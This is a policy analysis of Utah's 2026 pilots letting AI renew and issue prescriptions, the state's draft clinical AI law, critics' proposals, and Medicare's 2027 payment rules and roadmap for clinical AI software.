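By October 2026, Utah had approved three more pilots in which an AI handles prescriptions. Legion Health and August AI, like Doctronic, renew drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. From October 5, Nolla Health's AI could also assess a patient's acne and issue the first prescription, though physicians had to approve its early decisions.

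| | Legion Health | August AI | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Renewals | Renewals | Diagnosis, first prescriptions and refills |
| **Drugs** | Long-term psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants | Common long-term drugs | Acne drugs applied to the skin |
| **Physicians approve beforehand** | First 250 requests | Until the company meets its benchmarks | First 100 patients |
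| **Physicians review afterwards** | Next 1,000 requests | Terms set in its agreement | Next 500 patients |
| **Physicians check a sample** | Monthly after that | Terms set in its agreement | Weekly after that |

Utah added a third company in October, Expect Fitness, whose AI designs pelvic floor exercises for women and does not prescribe drugs. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three October pilots could eventually provide care without human review.

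### Legion and August AI

Legion addresses a shortage of mental health providers in most Utah counties, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care, according to a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet. The AI cannot change a dose or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) or antipsychotics. It must hand the case to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts, severe side effects or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person.

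Legion's AI must agree with physicians in more than 98% of cases in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. That means physicians can disagree with it in at most four of the first 250 cases and nine of the next 1,000. If the AI's true agreement rate were 98%, it would have about a 44% chance of passing the first test by luck but less than a 1% chance of passing the second. However, physicians review the second-stage cases after the prescriptions have gone out.

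Two careful physicians may agree less often than these thresholds require. In Doctronic's May data, the second physician accepted about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had questioned. If Legion's reviewers differ as much, the company will have a reason to define agreement loosely.

Legion's drug list overlaps with Doctronic's, which includes the antidepressant sertraline, so a Utah patient could renew the same drug through either company. Only Legion has a published minimum for agreement with physicians.

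August AI, a health companion app, had not started its pilot by October 8. Under the general rules of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP), physicians must approve each refill until the company meets the benchmarks in its agreement. The AI can then send refills directly to pharmacists. OAIP publishes the drug list with each agreement, and the lists for the three renewal pilots range from about 20 to about 200 drugs.

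### Nolla's first prescriptions for acne

Nolla began in Norway. Nolla Health (2025) said it had treated more than 50,000 patients abroad before opening in more than 40 US states in September 2025. Adults in Utah use its Nolla Derm app. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the app's starting price as $4.99 a month.

The AI works from photos of the patient's face and the patient's answers to structured questions. It can choose only from a set of approved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). These include tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy forbids it to order any oral drug, including isotretinoin, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects.

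The system must block or escalate patients who:

- are under 18;
- are pregnant or breastfeeding;
- have severe acne or deep, painful cysts;
- have impaired organs or another known reason not to use the drugs.

OAIP defines severe acne as a score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale that usually runs from 0 (clear skin) to 4 (severe). Doctors normally give whole-number scores, so the cutoff presumably applies to a score the AI calculates.

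### Why a first prescription needs a diagnosis

Suppose a 34-year-old woman has red bumps on her cheeks and chin. If her doctor diagnosed acne last year and prescribed tretinoin, renewing the prescription mainly requires checking that she still needs and tolerates the drug. Her experience with it is also useful evidence.

If nobody has diagnosed her, the AI must first decide whether she has acne. Rosacea and perioral dermatitis, a rash around the mouth, can look like acne in a photo, and tretinoin can irritate both. Even if she has acne, a hormone disorder or another drug may be causing it. The AI then has to judge how severe it is, choose a treatment and confirm that she is not pregnant, without any record of how her skin reacts.

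The list of approved treatments limits the damage from a mistake, but the AI could still choose a standard acne treatment for someone with rosacea. A reviewing physician who sees only the same photos and answers could make the same mistake. Photos also leave out anything the patient does not show, and redness can be harder to see on dark skin. Regulators would need Nolla's results by skin tone, especially since much of its early experience comes from outside the United States.

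Acne is still a sensible place to start, because the wrong cream usually causes irritation or delay, and a patient can stop using it. Other conditions could be riskier. OAIP's director, Zach Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive in March that AI might handle routine diagnoses such as pink eye and urinary tract infections. But a painful red eye can threaten sight, and what seems like a simple urinary infection can involve the kidneys.

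### How physicians review Nolla's decisions

Published accounts describe the same three stages but differ on how strict they are. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that one physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. The third stage has weekly checks of a sample. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

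The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) describes oversight that becomes less strict in stages. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Reviews are weekly in the second stage, and in the third, physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month. OAIP wrote this as a general description of pilots that diagnose and treat patients, so Nolla's agreement may set different terms.

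Using two physicians would be an improvement on Doctronic's pilot. If both judge every case independently, OAIP can measure how often physicians agree and compare that with how often the AI agrees with them. But two reviews are expensive. At $150 an hour, $4.99 buys about two minutes of a physician's time, or one minute for each reviewer.

To leave the first stage, a company must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops," the conditions that require the AI to block or escalate a case. OAIP expects this result "across hundreds of cases," which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients unless repeat prescriptions count as separate cases.

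A perfect record on hard stops could also be weak evidence, because few patients may have one. If five of the first 100 patients were pregnant and the AI stopped all five, its true miss rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence limit. Reviewers also could not count a miss if the patient never mentioned the pregnancy.

Nolla claims that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. This figure is more relevant to Nolla's pilot than Doctronic's study of urgent-care visits was to renewals, because it concerns the treatment decisions Nolla's AI makes. But ASCO AI in Oncology's report of the claim omits the number of cases and whether clinicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Clinicians can also agree with a treatment when the AI's diagnosis is wrong, since some drugs, such as azelaic acid, are used for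 both acne and rosacea.

OAIP's reporting rules for these pilots are stricter than those in Doctronic's contract. Companies must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI then loses its autonomy, and physicians again review every case. Patients can also request a free telehealth visit with a physician at any hour.

Nolla has a weaker defense than Doctronic against FDA regulation. The federal exclusion for decision software does not cover software that analyzes medical images, and a photo taken to diagnose acne probably counts as a medical image. Nolla would therefore have trouble using the exclusion even while physicians approve every prescription. Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the product is a device that needed FDA permission before launch. She also questioned whether federal law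 lets an AI issue a first prescription.

### Advisers and hospitals

OAIP now sends proposals to its Healthcare AI Advisory Network, a group of local and national experts, and to independent clinicians. They judge whether the proposed care is appropriate, what could harm patients, and whether the evidence and safeguards are good enough. Most applicants revise their plans several times.

The State of Utah lists 12 members of the group, though the list is incomplete. They include a pharmacist, an emergency physician, a state legislator, the head of Utah's rural health association and Michelle Mello, one of the Doctronic pilot's critics. Others work in the industry, including Mark Sendak, who runs the health technology company Vega Health, and Ryan Morley, a partner at SpringTide Ventures. Their experience is useful, but people who build or fund health technology may benefit if the state's program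 grows.

The group could have a lot to review. In its undated slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. If each needs several rounds of revision, unpaid or part-time advisers could struggle to examine them all closely.

Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health also joined the program in October, signing contracts to test AI tools and report back to the state, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). OAIP wants academic health organizations and technical auditors to check developers' claims, partly by examining decision logs and trying to make the safeguards fail.

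The health systems probably have their own reasons to take part. They would gain early experience with the technology and some influence over rules that will affect their clinics. They may also end up treating patients whom an AI has misjudged.

Hospitals could supply the laboratory results and later diagnoses missing from the data on Doctronic. But the decision logs OAIP describes do not identify patients, so evaluators could not match them to hospital records. To find out whether a renewal led to an emergency visit, the state would need a secure way to link the logs to those records, with patients' permission. Three members of the advisory group also work at these two institutions, so their colleagues may test tools that the members helped to vet.

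### Utah's draft law on clinical AI

On November 24, OAIP and Representative Dave Shallenberger released draft legislation for the 2027 session. It would put clinical AI into three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026):

- **Assistive:** the system may suggest a diagnosis or draft a note, but a licensed provider decides what happens.
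- **Directive:** the system acts before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol.
- **Integrated autonomous:** the system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review."

For a review to be meaningful, a provider must examine the specific result for the specific patient before it takes effect and have the power to reject it. Checking a sample or reviewing a case afterwards would not count. Nor would a review by someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

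Under this definition, physicians would not provide meaningful review in the later phases of any of Utah's prescribing pilots. Even in Doctronic's Phase 1, the review might not qualify if the physician cannot see a blood test needed for the decision. The medical board made a similar complaint about the pilot.

The draft would allow directive and autonomous AI to operate under a regulatory mitigation agreement, but the agreement could not waive malpractice liability. Anyone who controls such a system could be sued as a health care provider, and an injured patient could recover the full damages from any one controller. That would make it easier to hold a company responsible when the physician named on a prescription never saw the case.

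Existing law also limits a pilot to three years, so a company operating under a temporary agreement might have to stop using a safe product unless lawmakers created a permanent route. OAIP calls the draft "not set in stone" and has asked for comments.

### Other states

Doctronic was discussing an expansion to Texas, Arizona and Missouri in early 2026, according to Gizmodo. BABL AI's *Utah Launches First State-Backed Pilot Allowing Autonomous AI to Renew Prescriptions* instead lists Arizona, Texas and Wyoming as states exploring similar approaches. Neither report describes a signed agreement to let an AI prescribe.

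Texas, Arizona and Delaware have sandbox laws or programs, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A sandbox makes a pilot possible, but a company still has to persuade officials that its product falls within the program and that the relevant medical rules can be waived.

Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act would extend the idea to federal regulations, with waivers lasting up to ten years. The waivers could help companies with FDA regulations, but they might not remove requirements that Congress wrote into law, such as the rule on who may prescribe.

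*CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that by December, states were moving ahead with sandboxes for health AI while federal regulation stalled. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told Hughes that the industry's main obstacle is proving that its tools work. More pilots would help only if states measured results in comparable ways. Legion's 98% threshold, Nolla's 96% claim and Doctronic's 97% claim concern different tasks and may rest on different definitions of agreement, even though the numbers are similar.

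Some states are more restrictive. Oregon's ban on "nonhuman" nurses protects titles, including advanced practice registered nurse. It would stop a company from calling its software a nurse, but it does not by itself determine which tasks software may perform. Quarles asks whether other states will go further and require a live, licensed human to issue every prescription. Such a law would block the later phases of Utah's pilots but would probably still allow an AI to prepare a prescription for a physician to approve.

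### The letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards

On July 30, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organizations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to press its members to oppose AI renewal systems until regulators had reviewed their safety and legality. They wanted current pilots suspended and new ones halted. The signers included a teachers' and health workers' union, the National Association of Social Workers, the National Health Law Program and Physicians for a National Health Program.

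They proposed five principles for medical boards:

1. A licensed clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances must be accountable for each prescription, diagnosis and treatment recommendation.
2. Companies must document when clinicians reject or override the AI.
3. Patients must know when AI is involved and how much a physician has reviewed.
4. Companies must keep records of the information the AI used, its recommendation and the clinician's response.
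5. Boards should work with federal regulators when a system may be a medical device.

The principles are less restrictive than the call for a suspension. Nolla's first stage could satisfy them if physicians had enough time and information, but its later stages could not, because patients would receive prescriptions before a clinician reviewed the prescriptions. The letter predates Nolla's launch, but its first principle expressly covers new prescriptions as well as renewals.

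The organizations' best argument is that a temporary pilot can make autonomous care seem normal before independent researchers have tested it. Utah added pilots before finishing its review of Doctronic's figures, which supports that concern. But a complete halt would prevent states from collecting evidence during the stage when physicians approve every prescription and the risk to patients is lowest.

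In June, the federation had told Utah's board that it had no guidance on AI acting autonomously. If the federation adopted the principles, they could influence boards across the country. States would still decide how much power those boards have, as Utah did when it refused its board's request.

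## The federal plan to pay for clinical AI, July to November 2026

On December 19, 2025, while Doctronic's pilot was starting in Utah, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in patient care. HHS includes CMS, the FDA and ARPA-H. It asked how regulation could encourage new products without endangering patients, how to simplify payment, and what research would help AI with complex cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS aims to accelerate healthcare AI adoption*.

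Hospitals answered that Medicare's payment policies are too narrow to cover many of the AI products now on sale, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, says that hospitals have put administrative AI first as a result, because it brings in money more reliably than AI that helps treat patients.

At a roundtable held by the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, participants warned that diagnostic models learn mainly from data on adults aged 20 to 40. They said this makes the models less reliable for children and older people. If they are right, this is a serious problem for Medicare, whose patients are mostly older.

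HHS officials summarized the responses on June 25, 2026. Respondents wanted the department to coordinate its agencies, help put AI into practice and oversee it, and help evaluate products, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). The officials adopted these as their three priorities. A week later, CMS took up payment, which was not among them.

### Why an algorithm is hard to price

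Medicare bases its hospital outpatient fees on the resources a service uses, such as staff time, supplies and equipment. Palmer (2026) writes in *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software* that CMS can estimate the cost of a cotton swab or the wear on a CT scanner. An algorithm that predicts heart risk from a CT scan uses almost none of these resources.

The price hospitals pay is also a poor guide to what Medicare should pay, because some vendors charge for each use and others sell a subscription. Suppose two hospitals each pay $100,000 a year for unlimited use of a program. One analyzes 200 scans a year, at $500 each, and the other analyzes 2,000, at $50 each. If Medicare paid $200 per scan, the first hospital would lose $300 on each and the second would make $150. Both would earn more by running the program more often, whether or not patients needed it.

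Software that acts by itself fits Medicare's payment system even worse. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), from the health technology research institute PHTI, draws on a May workshop that used high blood pressure as its example. When an AI drafts a dose change for a clinician to approve, Medicare can pay the clinician for the review. One clinician at the workshop complained that such tools only create more work between visits, taking time that could go to a billable appointment. When the AI changes the dose itself, there is no visit and hardly any clinician time to pay for.

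Paying a fixed sum per patient removes the incentive to provide more services, but it may not be enough to get AI adopted. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organizations with contracts that reward them for holding down total costs. Only a third had adopted digital technology for a common, high-priority chronic condition, and they used it to supplement traditional care, not replace it. Clinics must pay for a redesign upfront, while any savings come later and partly go to others.

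### The July proposals and the November rules

CMS issued its proposed 2027 outpatient rule on July 2. The rule would create a category called Software as a Medical Service for programs that analyze patient data and produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation, according to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. CMS would give 36 billing codes a new label, O1, and move 21 of them from ordinary payment groups to groups for new technology, which it uses when it has few past claims to base a price on.

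One of the 21 codes is for software that estimates a patient's risk of a fracture from a CT scan:

| | 2026 | 2027, as proposed in July |
|---|---|---|
| **CMS's name for the category** | Software as a Service | Software as a Medical Service |
| **Payment group** | Ordinary outpatient group | New Technology group |
| **Payment label** | None specific to software | O1 |
| **Rate** | Existing rate | About the same |

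A hospital using the program would see little change in its income. CMS could track software claims as a group and see how fast they grow. Rates across the category would run from $21 to $900 per use. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) called the proposal a "holding pen," and Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Palmer that it "definitely doesn't expand" payment for AI.

The bigger payment question was whether to discount the software when a hospital bills for it and the scan together. CMS proposed to pay for both in full but asked for views on a discount. Many vendors want full payment. MedPAC, the independent agency that advises Congress on Medicare, has cautioned that separate payment could drive overuse. A discount could apply to most clinical algorithms, since they nearly always work on a scan or test that someone else has billed for.

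CMS also proposed to move ten codes for algorithms that analyze laboratory data, such as a second computer reading of a genetic sequence, into the same system. Patients who had paid nothing for these analyses could then owe a share. The usual 20% patient share under Medicare would be about $80 for the cheapest code, which CMS priced at $401.

Another change raises the standard of evidence for extra Medicare payments. Makers of FDA-designated breakthrough devices, a growing number of which use AI, could get these payments without showing that their products were substantially better for patients. CMS ended that exemption for inpatient care in August, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), and had proposed to end it for outpatient care too.

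CMS finalized the outpatient rule on November 3 and announced the final physician rule a day later. Bettelheim reports that Medicare now recognizes software as a medical service for payment purposes. It is unconfirmed whether CMS kept all 21 code changes, moved the laboratory codes or decided against a discount. The physician rule clarified how AI can support prevention during Medicare's annual wellness visits.

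CMS has delayed until 2029 its plan to stop paying for remote patient monitoring by outside companies. The virtual care industry had protested the plan, according to *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026). The delay probably makes ACCESS less urgent for companies that track patients' blood pressure for clinics, because they can collect ordinary fees for that work for longer.

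The new category would not clearly help Doctronic, because its definition covers software that produces information or advice, and issuing a prescription renewal is an action. For care of that kind, CMS's plans depend on ACCESS and any programs that develop from it.

### The November roadmap

CMS set out those plans in an eight-page roadmap, also published in November. CMS told Bettelheim that it gives direction on future ways to pay. The roadmap does not create any payments, so each proposal would still need a rule, a trial or a new law.

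The roadmap calls for payment by outcome when AI helps manage chronic disease, prevent illness, screen patients or coach them on their habits. This is simplest for chronic disease, because outcomes such as lower blood pressure can appear within months. Screening might prevent a cancer death ten years later, which is too long for a company to wait for payment. CMS would probably have to pay for something it can measure sooner, such as completed screenings, which would bring back the incentive to do more of them.

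PHTI recommends setting rates high enough at first to attract developers, then lowering them as use grows and costs fall. ACCESS already pays less after a patient's first year.

The administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care. To do so, it would have to change the program's ban on ordinary fees for enrolled patients or make the payment cover much more than one group of conditions. Primary care doctors also see people with a new lump or unexplained tiredness, for whom there is no target to reach. In July, CMS asked for ideas on how to pay for technology-enabled primary care, including care that uses chatbots.

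The roadmap outlines partnerships with states to test other ways of paying under Medicaid, the insurance program for people with low incomes that states run with federal money. Medicaid patients differ from the older people in ACCESS, so a good Medicare result might not carry over. Each state also runs its own program, which would make a single national design difficult.

CMS does not plan to require anyone to use AI. It would begin with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy where the evidence supports it. Physicians and technology advocates argued about giving AI more autonomy at a Consumer Technology Association event after the FDA's August discussion paper. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association (AMA), used Utah's refills as his example, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*.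 He said a doctor may notice a tremor when a patient walks in and realize that a refill is unsafe. The consultant Marc Paradis replied that AI will soon detect such signs, including some that people cannot perceive.

Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine questioned whether a clinician should always check the AI. She argued that mandatory review can delay care without improving it, particularly in tasks such as image analysis where AI has already done well. Her argument is sound for those tasks, but AI does not yet have that record in drug treatment for high blood pressure. PHTI cites randomized trials in which AI that assists clinicians helped lower blood pressure, but for autonomous AI it cites a 24-week coaching pilot with no comparison group.

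### What "better than today" would have to measure

The roadmap proposes a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness. CMS accepts that AI can invent facts, treat groups of patients unfairly and expose private data. It wants to weigh these risks against "the delayed access, inconsistent quality, and avoidable errors of the status quo." This is reasonable, since ordinary care also harms people, but whether an AI meets the standard depends heavily on whose current care it is compared with.

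PHTI suggests comparing AI with what the health system would really have achieved without it, across a whole population, and not with an ideal. Fewer than one in four American adults with high blood pressure have it under control, so the population average is a low bar. An invented example with 1,000 patients shows how an AI could clear it and still make most of them worse off:

| | Patients | Under control today | Under control with AI |
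|---|---|---|---|
| **Have a regular doctor** | 600 | 210 (35%) | 150 (25%) |
| **Get no regular care** | 400 | 20 (5%) | 100 (25%) |
| **All** | 1,000 | 230 (23%) | 250 (25%) |

If the AI replaced everyone's care, the overall share of patients with controlled blood pressure would rise by two percentage points, but 60 fewer patients with a doctor would have theirs under control. If only the 400 people without regular care used it, a total of 310 patients would have controlled blood pressure. CMS would therefore need separate results for each group and a rule about whose care the AI may replace.

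For people who get no care now, almost any helpful treatment is an improvement. But a wrong drug can still hurt them, so the standard would need a minimum level of safety as well as a comparison with their current care. A nurse who calls patients each month might also do better than the AI for the same money, and comparing the AI with no care would not show this.

CMS would also need similar groups to compare, which random assignment in ACCESS can provide. If the small-business roundtable was right about training data, CMS should look separately at the oldest patients.

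Stephanie Carlton, CMS's deputy administrator and chief clinical AI officer, says the choice of outcomes will depend on whether a program covers primary care, specialty care or the total cost of care. She wants to collect only the data needed to show that the technology works and causes no harm, and to avoid building a "quality industrial complex." That would spare small clinics some paperwork, but finding rare harms requires a lot of data.

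Suppose ordinary renewals cause serious harm once in 1,000 cases and an AI cuts that rate in half. A trial would need about 47,000 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Utah's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. A much smaller trial would be enough to measure an effect on blood pressure, so CMS could easily end up with good evidence of benefit and very little evidence about serious harm.

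The care that "today" refers to will also change. If CMS keeps comparing new products with the care of 2026, an AI could pass in 2032 even if it does worse than clinics do that year.

### What the roadmap could mean for state waivers

Carlton has pointed to state pilots as one way to evaluate higher-risk uses of AI, so CMS apparently sees some value in programs like Utah's. The rest of this subsection is inference.

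Utah's pilot resembles the roadmap's approach to autonomy in that physicians check less as the company collects results. But a state that wanted its waiver to count toward federal payment would need a comparison group, which Doctronic's pilot lacks. States also run Medicaid, so Utah could in principle combine a waiver with a payment trial and follow patients through their insurance claims. The claims would show hospital visits that Doctronic never hears about.

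In the roadmap, however, CMS says it wants national standards to spare developers a patchwork of state rules, and state waivers are part of that patchwork. A national standard could allow an AI that met it to operate in every state. But it could also forbid renewals without prior review, and Utah would then have to stop the later phases of its pilot.

CMS could not impose such a standard on all medical practice, because federal law leaves that to the states. It could attach conditions to its own payments, but a company that charges patients $4 in cash could ignore those conditions. A broader requirement would take an act of Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a general AI bill that seeks consistent national standards, according to *HLB's Digital Health Blog* (Hooper Lundy, 2026).

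### Who is liable

Federal payment would spread clinical AI before courts have settled who is liable for its mistakes. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner (2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*) that the provider using the tool is liable in most states. He described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them.

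In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Its policy is that a hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a particular product should be liable for harmful errors. The AMA also objects to contracts that shift a vendor's legal costs onto its customers (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

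The AMA's best argument is that a doctor often cannot check what the AI relied on. A recommendation may look sensible even though the AI used an old diagnosis or lacked a blood test. A broad shield, however, could leave patients with nobody to sue. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of heart-screening software escaped liability because its license left final decisions to doctors. If a law had also protected the doctor, the family might have recovered nothing. A shield would be fairer to patients if it applied only where the developer accepts liability and has the insurance to pay.

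Doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). This is a problem for any plan that relies on physician review, including CMS's. Reviewers who expect legal trouble for disagreeing will agree more often, which will raise the AI's agreement rate even if the AI hasn't improved.

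Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their products perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. State legislators introduced many bills on harm from AI in 2026, but none had passed when Manatt Health published its *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

### Rural and safety-net hospitals

Hospitals that serve rural areas or many uninsured patients may lack the money and staff to adopt AI, and delayed outcome payments would add to the strain. Even Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, struggled to expand a blood pressure program that used algorithms and home readings, partly because the program required investment and had no lasting source of payment.

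Patients may not need their hospital to buy anything, because an ACCESS company can enroll them directly. But if outside companies earn the payments for stable patients, a rural hospital could be left with the expensive emergencies when patients get worse, and lose some of the income that helps it stay open.

### Paying for labor that nobody performs

AI could also leave Medicare paying for time that doctors no longer spend. If a $100 visit takes 20 minutes, a doctor can bill $300 an hour. If AI cuts the visit to ten minutes and the fee stays the same, patients may get appointments sooner, but the doctor can bill Medicare $600 an hour.

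CMS could lower the fee, but participants in the PHTI workshop expected providers to respond by avoiding AI or using it only where it was profitable. If the fee fell to $50, the physician would earn no more than before and would still have to buy the software.

CMS's administrator, Mehmet Oz, concedes part of the objection. In September he said AI would "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, but that the later savings would be worth it, according to *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026). Outcome payments are CMS's main way of getting those savings, but they do not change the fees for ordinary visits, and most American health care is still paid for through such fees. Carlton hopes ACCESS will show by December 2028 that technology can have a "massively deflationary impact" on costs.
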